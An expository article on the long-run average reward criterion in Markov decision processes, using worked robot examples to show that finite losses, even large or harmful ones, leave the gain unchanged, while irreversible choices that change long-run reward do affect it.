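# Why the long-run average reward criterion ignores finite losses

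## Markov decision processes and the long-run average reward

The long-run average reward, or gain, scores a way of acting in an endless decision problem by its average reward per step as the number of steps goes to infinity. Howard (1960) examined the criterion in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, an early book on the mathematics of sequential decisions. The criterion is now one of the two main ones in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The other is the discounted total, which gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones.

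A loss with a finite total, however large, does not change the long-run average reward, but a single choice can determine the entire average if it determines where the agent ends up. Both facts follow from the definitions below, and they matter wherever an agent can do damage.

### States, actions and policies

Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) describes a system with finitely many states. Once a day, a decision maker observes the current state and picks one of finitely many actions. The decision maker then receives an income that depends on the state and action, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on that state and action. This is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Today the decision maker is called the "agent", the income the "reward" and the day a "step".

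A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy sets the action, or the probabilities of the actions, based only on the current state, so it doesn't change over time. Under a stationary policy, the system moves among its states with fixed probabilities and is called a Markov chain. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the sum, over all actions available in s, of the probability of choosing that action under the policy times the probability that it leads to s′.

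Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, divide the states of a chain into two kinds by counting visits. A state is recurrent if a process that starts there returns with probability 1, in which case it returns infinitely often. A state is transient if the probability of return is some p below 1. The expected number of visits to a transient state, counting the first, is 1/(1 − p), which is always finite. It is ten if p is 0.9 and a thousand if p is 0.999.

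Recurrent states form recurrent classes, which are sets of states that can all reach one another and that the process cannot leave. Every finite chain has at least one recurrent class, and the process eventually enters one and stays there. Finding these classes is routine. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) cites an algorithm by Fox and Landi that identifies the recurrent classes and the transient states from the transition probabilities.

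### The gain and the discounted total

The obvious score for a policy is the total reward it brings. In a problem without an end this usually fails, because a policy that earns 1 per step and a policy that earns 2 per step both have an infinite total. The gain avoids the infinity by dividing before taking the limit. For a policy π and a starting state s,

g(π, s) = limit, as T → ∞, of (1/T) × E[r(0) + r(1) + … + r(T − 1)],

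where r(t) is the reward at step t and E is the expected value when the agent starts in s and follows π.

A small example shows how to compute the long-run average reward, or gain. The Indian Institute of Science lecture slides *Optimality Conditions & Classification of Average Cost MDPs* give a chain with two states, 0 and 1. At each step, the chain moves from state 0 to state 1 with probability 0.2 and from state 1 to state 0 with probability 0.4. Otherwise it stays where it is. The reward per step is 1 in state 0 and 2 in state 1 (the slides treat these as costs, but the arithmetic is the same). In the long run, moves from 0 to 1 must be as frequent as moves back. If x is the share of time in state 0, then 0.2x = 0.4(1 − x), so x = 2/3. The gain is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3 from either starting state.

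The limit always exists for a stationary policy in a finite MDP, but it may not exist for other policies. IISc's companion slides, *Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs*, give an example with two states in which the agent can stay or switch at each step. State 1 gives a reward of 2 per step and state 2 gives −2. Suppose the agent spends 1 step in state 1, then 3 in state 2, then 9 in state 1, then 27 in state 2, and so on. The running average is 2 after the first stay, −1 after the second, about 1.08 after the third and −1 again after the fourth. The average never converges because each stay is long enough to outweigh everything before it, so the average keeps swinging between roughly 1 and −1.

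The discounted total handles the infinity differently. It picks a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, and multiplies the reward at step t by γ to the power t:

v(π, s) = E[r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …].

A stream of 1 per step now has the finite value 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

### Which states can the agent get back to?

Whether the gain varies with the starting state depends partly on which states the agent can reach from each state. Researchers classify MDPs on this basis.

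In an ergodic MDP, every stationary policy produces a chain in which all the states form one recurrent class. An example is a machine that is either running or broken. Whatever the operator does, a running machine has some chance of breaking, and a broken one has some chance of running again. The operator can change these probabilities but cannot avoid either state forever.

A unichain MDP meets a slightly looser condition. Every stationary policy produces exactly one recurrent class, but there may also be transient states. If the machine had a third state, "new in its crate", which it left on the first day and never re-entered, that state would be transient under every policy. Transience can also depend on the policy. If the operator has a maintenance routine that prevents breakdowns entirely, "broken" is transient under the policy that uses the routine and recurrent under a policy that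 doesn't.

An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. The stay-or-switch example is communicating because the agent can always switch. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives two equivalent conditions. One is that the diameter is finite, where the diameter is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the fastest policy for the trip. The other is that an agent that gives every action positive probability keeps revisiting every state.

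A weakly communicating MDP has a communicating set of states that the agent can never leave, plus possibly some states that are transient under every policy. For example, adding an entrance hall with a one-way door into the two stay-or-switch states makes a weakly communicating MDP.

An MDP is multichain if some stationary policy produces two or more recurrent classes. A simple example has three states: a fork, a left branch and a right branch. At the fork the agent picks a branch, and each branch leads only to itself. Left and right are therefore separate recurrent classes whichever branch the agent picks.

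These classes overlap. Every ergodic MDP is both unichain and communicating, and every unichain or communicating MDP is weakly communicating, as *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) sets out. An MDP that is not weakly communicating is always multichain, as Dewanto and Gallagher note, but a communicating MDP can be multichain too. Usage also varies. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) also requires the chains of an ergodic MDP to be aperiodic (with no fixed period in the times of return), and it uses "multichain" for the fully general case, which includes all the others. Here "ergodic" does not require aperiodicity, and "multichain" keeps the narrower meaning.

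An MDP can be both communicating and multichain, as the stay-or-switch example shows. The policy "always stay" produces two recurrent classes, one for each state, so the MDP is multichain. This policy's gain depends on the starting state, and is 2 from state 1 and −2 from state 2. The optimal gain is 2 from either state, because an agent that starts in state 2 can switch once and then stay in state 1.

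The same argument covers every communicating MDP. Suppose the best gain from state s were higher than the best gain from state s′. An agent in s′ could reach s in finite expected time and then follow an optimal policy from there. It would lose only a finite amount of reward on the way, which doesn't affect the average (the next section has the proof), so its gain from s′ would match the gain from s, contradicting the assumption. The argument still holds if some states are transient under every policy, because the agent always eventually leaves them for the communicating part. The optimal gain is therefore the same from every state in any weakly communicating MDP.

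In *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, Yu and Heidt (2026) explain that an agent in a weakly communicating MDP can always get out of a bad region, whereas in other MDPs a poor decision may be irreversible. At the fork, if the left branch gives a reward of 1 per step and the right branch gives 0, the optimal gain is 1 from the fork but 0 from the right branch, because no policy can undo the choice to go right.

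A policy with several recurrent classes can have different averages from different states, as "always stay" shows. But the optimal gain is the same from every state in a communicating MDP, even if the MDP is also multichain. IISc's teaching slides say that the "equal costs property", the same average from every state, does not hold in multichain MDPs, which is too strong as a statement about the optimal gain.

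Such MDPs are not unusual, and for this reason *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) argues that the unichain condition is too strict. Connecting two separate unichain problems with one action in each direction generally produces an MDP that is not unichain, because the agent can now settle on either side. The combined MDP is still weakly communicating, provided that the agent can return to the connected states.

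### Why use the average at all?

Many tasks don't come in episodes. Examples include routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling the temperature in a data centre (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019, *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*). In tasks like these there is no obvious reason to count this week's performance for more than next year's. Machado writes in lecture slides for a course at the University of Alberta that without discounting, all rewards matter equally.

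A discount factor is reasonable when it describes something real, and Dewanto and Gallagher list two such cases, an interest rate and a fixed chance 1 − γ at each step that something outside the agent's control ends the process. Often, though, nothing in the task corresponds to γ, and the designer adds it to keep the sums of rewards finite. The choice of γ can then change which action looks best. Naik and colleagues give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives a reward of 2 after five steps. The later reward is worth less than 0.13 now if γ = 0.5, and about 1.9 if γ = 0.99.

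Setting γ very close to 1, a natural response, can slow learning. Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, on a grid-navigation task with a range of discount factors. Low discount factors led to inferior policies, and high ones slowed learning. The boundary was about 0.83 for that task. It moved when they changed the number of states or the size of a reward, and it is hard to compute even for someone who knows the MDP completely. The long-run average reward criterion avoids this difficulty because it has no discount factor to choose.

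Naik and colleagues, who include Richard Sutton, go further and argue that discounting the objective of an endless task doesn't change how policies rank. Suppose we score a policy by its discounted total reward, averaged over the states in proportion to the time the agent spends in them. If the starting state follows those long-run proportions, so does the state at every later step, and the expected reward at each step equals the gain g. The score is therefore g + γg + γ²g + …, or g/(1 − γ). This multiplies every policy's gain by the same constant, so γ doesn't affect the ranking. They credit the point to the standard textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, which recommends the average reward for continuing tasks.

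Their other main argument concerns large problems, where the agent cannot store a separate choice for each state and must use a compressed policy. The usual discounted criterion requires a policy that is at least as good as every other policy from every state. There may be no such policy among the compressed ones, since one may do better from some states and another from others. The gain gives each policy a single number, so any two policies can be compared. This works only if a policy's gain doesn't depend on the starting state, which they assume but which can fail in a multichain MDP.

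They also object to scoring a policy from its starting state because this "gives undue importance to the early part of an agent's lifetime". That objection is reasonable for a data centre's thermostat, but the long-run average removes all weight from any finite opening period, not just the excess.

Dewanto and Gallagher grant that discounting also has advantages. Its theory holds for every class of MDP, whereas methods for the average reward often have to assume a particular class. The basic step of its algorithms multiplies the error by at most γ, which guarantees convergence, and its estimates can be less noisy. Dewanto and Gallagher still conclude that maximizing the average reward directly is worthwhile, but the benefits they list are for MDPs that are ergodic in the sense used here, with no transient states. They warn that in unichain MDPs, several policies can share the best gain while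 earning different rewards in the transient states.

### The running example

The smallest case of such a problem has two states, Start and Work. The agent begins in Start, where it has two actions, "careful" and "reckless". Both lead to Work with certainty, and Work leads only to itself.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | careful | 0 | Work |
| Start | reckless | −1000 | Work |
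| Work | continue | 1 | Work |

The agent could be a robot on its way to a job that will last forever, which either walks around the furniture or goes straight through it. The careful policy and the reckless policy differ only in this action, which the agent takes once, on the first step. No transition leads back to Start, so Start is transient under every policy and Work is the only recurrent class. The MDP is therefore unichain, and so weakly communicating, but it is not communicating.

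## Why any finite loss vanishes from the average

The careful robot earns nothing on the first step and 1 on every later step, so after T steps it has earned T − 1. The reckless robot has earned T − 1001. Dividing by T gives averages of 1 − 1/T and 1 − 1001/T, which differ by 1000/T.

| Steps | Careful average | Reckless average | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.9 | −99.1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | −0.001 | 1 |
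| 100,000 | 0.99999 | 0.98999 | 0.01 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.9999999 | 0.9998999 | 0.0001 |

Both averages tend to 1, so both policies have a gain of 1. Both are gain-optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher gain.

The same argument works for a loss of any size. If the total rewards of two policies never differ by more than L, their averages after T steps differ by at most L/T, which tends to 0 as T grows. A larger L makes the difference take longer to shrink but doesn't change the limit. For a loss of a billion, the difference falls to 0.001 after a trillion steps. The reckless robot stays 1000 behind the careful robot forever, but its loss per step shrinks towards 0.

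### Losses in transient states

The reckless action loses a fixed amount on a known step. In other problems, the agent may spend a random time in transient states and lose something at each step, so the proof has to cover this case too. We assume a unichain MDP with finitely many states, a stationary policy, and rewards between −R and R.

First, the expected time in transient states is finite. As noted earlier, a process that starts in a transient state with return probability p visits it 1/(1 − p) times on average. A process that starts elsewhere visits it at most that many times on average, because the expected number is 1/(1 − p) times the probability of ever getting there. Adding these bounds over all the transient states gives a finite number M.

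The expected total reward in transient states therefore lies between −RM and RM. It changes the average after T steps by at most RM/T, which tends to 0. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) likewise notes that the cost of passing through the transient states is finite, so it becomes negligible over an infinite horizon.

Let z be any state in the recurrent class. The process reaches z in finite expected time from every starting state, because there is no other recurrent class for it to end up in, and then returns to z repeatedly. Every round trip from z has the same expected reward C and the same expected length D, so the long-run average is C/D. The starting state affects only the reward collected before the first visit to z, which is finite, so the gain is C/D from every starting state.

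We can check this on the earlier chain, which moves from state 0 to state 1 with probability 0.2 and back with probability 0.4. Let z be state 0. Each round trip includes one step in state 0, which earns 1. With probability 0.2, it also includes a stay in state 1, which lasts 2.5 steps on average and earns 2 per step. The expected length of a round trip is therefore D = 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.5, and its expected reward is C = 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2. The gain is 2/1.5 = 4/3, as before.

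Zhu and Prieto-Rumeau (2008), in *Bias and Overtaking Optimality for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes*, derive a more exact version for continuous-time processes. Under their assumptions, the expected total reward up to time T is T times the gain plus a term that stays bounded. Plotted against T, the total approaches a straight line whose slope is the gain. An early loss lowers the line without changing its slope.

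### "Underselective"

The Start and Work problem closely resembles an example in Lewis and Puterman's *Bias Optimality*. In state 1, the agent chooses between action a, which gives a reward of 100, and action b, which gives a reward of 1. Both lead to state 2, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The long-run average is 1 either way, so an agent that maximizes it is indifferent between the two actions, although any rational decision-maker would prefer a. Lewis and Puterman call the criterion "underselective", meaning that it can leave many policies tied for best, including some that are clearly worse than others.

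The term "underselective" goes back at least to 1996. Hernández-Lerma and Vega-Amaya (1998), in *Infinite-horizon Markov control processes with undiscounted cost criteria*, call the average cost "grossly underselective". Zhu and Prieto-Rumeau call it "extremely underselective" and add that an optimal policy may behave arbitrarily badly for a long but finite time. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, describe the gain as "often too asymptotic".

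Tasks that end are an extreme case. A common way to fit such a task into an endless MDP is to add a final state that gives a reward of 0 forever. If every policy eventually reaches that state, every policy has a gain of 0, as Dewanto and Gallagher point out. A robot that crosses a room in ten steps scores the same as one that takes a million steps and breaks things on the way.

In *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024) conclude that gain-optimal policies are "arguably not highly suitable in practice". In their example, the operator of a simplified energy store buys energy at 2 per unit and sells it at 1, while local supply and demand randomly raise and lower the store's level. The store has a limited capacity, so its opening charge is worth only a finite amount. The gain is therefore the same whether the operator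 sells that charge well or badly before reaching the long-run pattern of trading.

A finite difference can disappear from the gain even without transient states, so Dewanto and Gallagher aren't quite right that the gain is the most selective criterion in that case. Suppose state B gives a reward of 3 and leads back to state A. In A, one action gives 0 and moves to B with probability 1/2, and the other gives −1 and always moves to B. With the first action, a round trip from A takes three steps on average and earns 3. With the second, it takes two steps and earns 2. Both policies therefore have a gain of 1, and both states are recurrent under either policy. But over T steps starting from A, the first policy's expected total approaches T − 2/3, while the second's alternates between T − 2 and T, averaging T − 1. A single large loss like the reckless robot's, however, does need a state that the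 agent leaves for good.

### Any policy, for any finite time

An agent can do much worse than take one reckless step and still be gain-optimal. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming, Lecture 12*, a distinctive feature of average-cost problems is that, for any fixed T, the cost up to time T does not matter and only the state at time T does.

Lewis and Puterman illustrate this with a warehouse whose manager uses an (s, S) rule, reordering when the stock falls below s and ordering enough to bring it up to S. Suppose many pairs of s and S achieve the best long-run average cost. The manager could use any of these pairs from the start, or follow any other ordering policy for a finite time before switching to one of them, and still achieve the optimal average. Even leaving the shelves empty for ten years would add only a finite cost, and the optimal rule would then have the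 same long-run average from any stock level. *Average Optimality in Nonhomogeneous Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes* makes the same observation about problems whose costs and probabilities change over time, where a solution that begins with poor decisions and then makes good ones can be average-optimal.

A loss can last any finite number of steps without changing the long-run average. In the earlier stay-or-switch example, state 2 gives −2 per step and state 1 gives 2. An agent that starts in state 2, waits N steps and then moves to state 1 for good has a gain of 2, whether N is ten or ten billion. An agent that never moves has a gain of −2. On any given day, the criterion therefore gives the agent no reason to move today rather than tomorrow, even though waiting forever is the worst thing it can do. This shows that a sequence of optimal policies can have a limit that is not optimal.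 Schochetman and Smith (1997), in *Existence and Discovery of Average Optimal Solutions in Deterministic Infinite Horizon Optimization*, list this among the criterion's pathologies.

They also suggest considering only stationary policies when costs and available decisions do not change over time. A stationary policy cannot depend on how many steps have passed, so this excludes "wait N steps, then move". But a randomized stationary policy can move with probability one in a million at each step, which gives it a gain of 2 and an expected wait of a million steps. The restriction also does not help in the robot example, because the careful and reckless policies are both stationary and deterministic, and they still tie.

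For deterministic problems that change over time, Schochetman and Smith propose a better test. They call a strategy efficient if it reaches each state on its path with the highest possible total reward. This test distinguishes the two robots, since both are in Work after one step but the reckless one has lost 1000 getting there. They prove that an efficient strategy always exists, and that it is average-optimal under a condition on which states the agent can reach. Without such a condition, an efficient strategy may not be average-optimal. At the fork between a left branch that gives 1 per step and a right branch that gives 0, going right is efficient because no other way of reaching the right branch gives more reward, but it is not average-optimal.

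### Disasters that thin out, and losses that recur

Even an infinite number of disasters can leave the gain unchanged. Suppose an agent causes a loss of 1000 at every square-numbered step (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). By step T it has caused about √T disasters and a total loss of about 1000√T, so the average loss per step is about 1000/√T, which tends to 0. After a million steps, the agent has caused 1,000 disasters and the average loss is 1 per step. After a trillion steps, it has caused a million disasters and lost a billion, but the average loss is 0.001 per step.

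The average loss vanishes as long as the total loss grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. Even a disaster at every prime-numbered step would leave the gain unchanged, because the fraction of steps that are prime approaches zero. This fraction shrinks slowly, so with a loss of 1,000 per disaster, the average loss after a trillion steps would still be about 38 per step.

A stationary policy in a finite MDP cannot produce this pattern, because the agent eventually stops visiting the transient states and keeps returning to the recurrent ones at a positive rate. Disasters can keep happening but become ever rarer only if the agent's behaviour changes over time, as when a learning agent makes risky experiments less and less often.

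Unlike a finite loss, a loss that recurs at a positive rate lowers the gain. Losing 1000 once every 10,000 steps lowers it by 1000/10,000 = 0.1, however long the agent runs. A permanent drop in reward is the extreme case, in which a loss occurs at every step.

A small change to the running example makes the reckless robot's loss recur. Suppose each step in Work has a 1 in 9,999 chance of ending the job and sending the robot back to Start. The robot then spends an average of 9,999 steps in Work per visit, so a round trip from Start takes 10,000 steps on average. The careful robot earns an average of 9,999 per trip, for a gain of 0.9999, while the reckless robot earns 8,999, for a gain of 0.8999. The action and the damage are the same as before, but now only the careful policy is optimal. The damage lowers the gain only if the designer models the robot's work as a series of long jobs rather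 than one endless job.

The criterion also ranks a single loss of a billion as better than a loss of 1000 every 10,000 steps. The single loss gives a higher total reward only once the recurring losses add up to more than a billion. That takes about ten billion steps, or about 317 years at one step per second.

### Should start-up costs matter?

One reasonable defence of ignoring finite losses is that if a process is going to run for ever, its start-up costs shouldn't determine how it runs. Nobody would choose a worse cooling system for a data centre because it was cheaper to operate on the first day. Schochetman and Smith call the criterion "extraordinarily underselective", but they also list several advantages, including that it is a numerically stable substitute for discounting when the discount factor is close to 1.

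The defence works when the start-up loss is small compared with the reward the process collects in its actual lifetime, and when later reward can make up for it. Reinhardt and colleagues consider an industrial process that takes one step per hour for 20 years, or 175,200 steps. If the robot worked on that schedule, its reckless first step would lose about 0.6% of its lifetime reward. For many purposes that loss is negligible, and an infinite horizon is a harmless simplification.

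But the gain is the same for losses that are not negligible. A first-step loss of 200,000 would exceed all the reward the robot collected in its 20 years, and its gain would still be 1. The defence also fails if later reward can't compensate for the loss. If the −1000 represents an injury to someone in the robot's way, its later work doesn't undo the injury.

Even when the loss is small, the defence shows only that the start shouldn't outweigh the long run. It gives no reason to ignore the start when the long run is the same either way. The careful robot does better on the first step and no worse later, so to prefer it we need only accept that more reward at one step, and no less at any other, is an improvement.

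## When one choice decides the whole average

The reckless robot's loss doesn't affect the long-run average because both robots end up in Work and earn the same reward there. If two actions lead to places with different rewards, the choice between them affects every later step, so the difference remains in the average however long the robot runs.

### Where a run can end

Suppose a stationary policy produces m recurrent classes. The process eventually enters one of the classes for good, and the reward it collects on the way vanishes from the average as before. Inside class k, the round-trip argument from the unichain case gives a fixed average, g_k. This leaves

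g(π, s) = p_1(s) g_1 + p_2(s) g_2 + … + p_m(s) g_m,

where p_k(s) is the probability that a process starting in s ends up in class k. Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, describe the gain as an "absorption-weighted average" of the rewards in the recurrent classes. With only one class, its probability is 1 and the formula reduces to the unichain result.

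We can find the probability of ending in each class by looking one step ahead. Suppose a transient state keeps the process with probability 0.5, sends it to class A with probability 0.3 and sends it to class B with probability 0.2. The probability p of ending in A satisfies p = 0.3 + 0.5p, so p = 0.6. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) gives the general version in matrix form. If T holds the transition probabilities among the transient states, and S_k holds the probabilities of stepping from each transient state into each state of class k, then (I − T)⁻¹ S_k gives the probability of entering class k at each of its states. Adding these up gives p_k. The inverse equals I + T + T² + …, which counts the expected visits to each transient state. In the example, the process makes 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 expected visits to the transient state, each with a 0.3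 chance of moving to A, which again gives 0.6.

The transient states therefore matter to the gain only through where they lead. Their rewards don't appear in the formula at all.

### A gamble with a 1% risk

We now give the robot a third action in Start, "gamble", and add a state called Trap. For example, gambling could mean taking the stairs to save time, with a 1% chance of a fall that permanently disables the robot.

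| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | careful | 0 | Work |
| Start | reckless | −1000 | Work |
| Start | gamble | 10 | Work (probability 0.99) or Trap (0.01) |
| Work | continue | 1 | Work |
| Trap | continue | 0 | Trap |

Work and Trap are separate recurrent classes, with gains of 1 and 0. Gambling has a gain of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, while the careful action has a gain of 1. The 10 doesn't affect the gain, so the 1% risk alone makes gambling rank lower. The reckless action also has a gain of 1, so the criterion ranks a guaranteed loss of 1000 above the gamble.

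The gambler does better over a short horizon. After T steps, the careful robot has earned T − 1 and the gambler has earned 10 + 0.99(T − 1) on average, so the gambler is ahead for the first thousand steps. The gamble also has the higher discounted total unless γ is above about 0.999. In general, the careful robot catches up after about B/q steps, where B is the immediate payoff and q is the risk. With a payoff of 10 million and a risk of 1%, that takes a billion steps. Because the careful robot always catches up eventually, the careful action has the higher gain however large the payoff is. This is true even if the risk is one in a million, because 0.999999 is still less than 1.

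The risk lowers the gain only because the robot earns less in Trap than in Work. If the robot fell on someone on its way down the stairs, with a penalty of a million, the gain of gambling would still be 0.99, since the robot incurs that penalty only once. If a trapped robot kept earning 1 per step, its gain would be 1 and the criterion would not penalize the fall.

### Which irreversible choices count?

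Yu and Heidt describe two forms of irreversibility. An agent may leave a region it can never re-enter, or enter one it can never leave. A robot that goes down a steep slope may be unable to climb back, and a risky route may permanently damage its parts. They argue that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions is a multichain problem.

An irreversible choice affects the gain only if it changes the long-run reward rate the agent earns afterward. Irreversible damage that leaves this rate unchanged is a finite loss. For example, the reckless action is irrevocable, yet the original problem with only Start and Work is unichain.

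### Two nested equations

In a multichain MDP, an optimal policy has to do two things, which Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, separate into a navigation problem and a long-run problem. The agent must steer towards the best region it can reach, and it must earn as much as possible once there. Each task has its own equation. The first is

g\*(s) = max over actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) g\*(s′),

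where g\*(s) is the optimal gain from s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over the next states s′. The best gain available now equals the best expected gain available after one more step. The second equation is

g\*(s) + h(s) = max over actions a in A\*(s) of { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) },

where A\*(s) contains only the actions that achieve the maximum in the first equation. The number h(s) measures the finite advantage or disadvantage of being in state s, and is closely related to the bias, the subject of the next section.

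In Start, the expected gain in the first equation is 1 for careful, 1 for reckless and 0.99 for gamble, which rules out gamble before its reward of 10 enters any calculation. Only careful and reckless remain in the second equation. If we set h(Work) = 0, careful gives 0 and reckless gives −1000, so careful achieves the maximum and h(Start) = −1. A policy that achieves both maxima in every state is gain-optimal, but the converse is false, since the reckless policy does not achieve the second maximum and still has the optimal gain of 1.

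Wang and Atia explain that the gain g has to come first because a state is worth roughly t × g + h over a long horizon of t steps. A difference of 0.01 in gain is worth 0.01t, which eventually exceeds any fixed difference in immediate reward or in h.

Neither equation is enough alone. The first contains no rewards, so any constant satisfies it. Suppose the only actions in Start are careful and "wait", and waiting earns a reward of 0 and leaves the robot in Start. Waiting for one step doesn't reduce the best gain the robot can still reach, so a robot that chose actions by the first equation alone could wait forever and earn nothing. The second equation rules out waiting because careful gives h(Work) = 0, while waiting gives only h(Start) = −1.

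Zurek and Chen point out that dropping the restriction to A\*(s) can also produce a wrong gain. In the waiting example, suppose g(Start) = 5, g(Work) = 1, h(Start) = 0 and h(Work) = 5. The first equation holds in Start because waiting preserves the supposed gain of 5. Without the restriction, the second also holds there, because careful gives 0 + 5 and the left-hand side is 5 + 0. Both equations hold in Work as well. But a gain of 5 is impossible because no reward in the problem exceeds 1. The error arises because waiting achieves the maximum in the first equation while careful achieves it in the second. Restoring the restriction removes careful from the second equation, which then fails.

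Yu and Heidt compute the optimal gain in three steps. They first identify the regions where the agent could stay forever, using only the list of possible transitions. They then find the best gain within each region. Finally, they work out where the agent should settle, giving it a single reward equal to the region's gain when it settles and counting every reward on the way as 0.

Maximizing only the long-run average reward can lead an agent to take a route with a large, avoidable loss. In one example, three states form a loop, and the agent can leave the first state for one that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. From the second state, it can go straight to the first and lose K, or go through the third and collect a reward of 2. Both routes have a long-run average reward, or gain, of 1 however large K is, and a method that looks for the quickest exit takes the direct route and loses K.

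### What one agent lives through

A robot that gambles reaches Work with probability 0.99, and its long-run average reward is then 1. With probability 0.01 it falls into Trap, and its average is then 0. If 10,000 robots each gamble once, about 9,900 will average 1 and about 100 will average 0. The mean across all the robots is therefore about 0.99, although no single robot has that long-run average.

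In a unichain MDP, the long-run average of a run under a stationary policy equals the gain with probability 1, because almost all runs eventually visit the same states in the same proportions. The two can differ only when a run may settle in classes with different gains.

*Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) distinguishes two objectives. Under the expectation view, the agent maximizes the expected long-run average. Under the satisfaction view, it tries to make its own run's average reach some threshold with at least a given probability. Careful is better than gamble under both views, because it has the higher expected average and reaches an average of 1 with certainty. If a successful gamble instead led to a job that gave a reward of 2 per step, the expected average would be 1.98, and gamble would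 be better under the expectation view, although 1% of the robots would still earn nothing forever. An agent that had to guarantee an average of at least 1 would still choose careful.

Chatterjee and colleagues combine the two views by maximizing the expected average subject to a guarantee. In one of their examples, an investor wants the highest expected long-run average, provided that the realized average is non-negative with probability at least 95%. They show that the best policy may require randomization and memory. Randomizing can help when, for example, one fund always averages 0 and another averages either 10 or −1 forever, with equal probability. Buying the second fund for certain breaks the guarantee. Buying it with probability 0.1, and the first fund otherwise, gives exactly a 5% risk of a negative average and an expected average of 0.45.

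A guarantee of this kind protects against a small chance of a permanently bad outcome. Maximizing the expected gain can mean accepting that chance in exchange for a better average in other runs. Finite losses still don't count under either criterion, because both depend only on each run's long-run average.

### The delivery robot

The agent takes the gamble once. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that can face a risk on every trip. The robot earns 100 points for each successful delivery and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, with a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps and carries no risk.

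A successful direct trip earns 90 points, so the average for one trip is 0.99 × 90, or about 89. The safe route earns 80. The direct route's advantage is even larger per step, at about 8.9 points against 4. A robot that will make only one delivery should therefore take the direct route.

These figures leave out the deliveries that a destroyed robot never makes. If the robot always takes the direct route, its chance of surviving n trips is 0.99^n, which tends to 0. It makes 100 trips on average, of which 99 succeed, so its expected lifetime total is 99 × 90 = 8,910 points. Its gain is 0, because an expected total that never exceeds 8,910 is divided by an ever longer time. The safe route earns 80 points every 20 steps forever, so its gain is 4 points per step.

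| Steps | Chance that the direct-route robot survives | Its expected average per step | Safe route's average per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90% | 8.5 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 5.6 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.004% | 0.89 | 4 |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.089 | 4 |

The direct route has the higher expected total for about the first 1,900 steps. After that the safe route is ahead for good.

A robot could also make some direct trips and then switch permanently to the safe route. It survives n direct trips with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the gain of this plan is 4 × 0.99ⁿ. The gain is 3.96 after one direct trip and about 2 after 69. Zurek and Chen call actions that lower the best reachable gain "gain-dropping" and prove a limit on how many an agent can take on average. Here each direct trip lowers the expected reachable gain by 0.04. That gain starts at 4, cannot fall below 0 and never rises on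 average, so the robot can make at most 4/0.04 = 100 direct trips on average, which is the number it makes if it never switches.

Baumann and colleagues use the robot to illustrate the difference between an average over many runs and the average along one run. They warn that average-reward reinforcement learning still takes an expectation, so it doesn't remove this difference in general. Their main evidence is a betting game in which a player's stake grows by 50% or shrinks by 40% on the toss of a fair coin. If players always bet everything, their expected wealth grows by 5% per round, but a typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5% per round. The stakes can grow without limit, so the results for finite MDPs with bounded rewards don't apply to this game.

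For the delivery robot, the gain already gives the sensible answer. The direct route has a gain of 0, and almost every robot that keeps taking it also has a long-run average of 0, because someone eventually destroys it. Taking the expectation over an endless future corrects the misleading figure of 89 points, which comes from looking only one trip ahead.

### When ruin is unavoidable

Unlike the delivery robot, few real machines have a perfectly safe alternative. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it fails and 0 forever after. In one mode it fails with probability 0.001 per step, and in another with probability 0.1. It works for 1,000 steps on average in the first mode and 10 in the second, so its expected lifetime rewards are 1,000 and 10. Because both are finite, the gain is 0 in either mode.

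As in tasks that end, the only recurrent class has reward 0, so all the states in which the machine works are transient and their rewards don't affect the average. An operator who maximized the gain would have no reason to prefer the mode that lasts a hundred times longer.

The same thing happens to the delivery robot if its safe route carries a one-in-a-million chance of destruction per trip. The robot would earn about 80 million points in its lifetime on that route, compared with 8,910 on the direct one, but both routes would have a gain of 0. Likewise, if every step in Work carried a small chance of permanent failure, the gamble would tie with the careful action. The 1% risk therefore affects the comparison only when the alternative can continue forever without failing.

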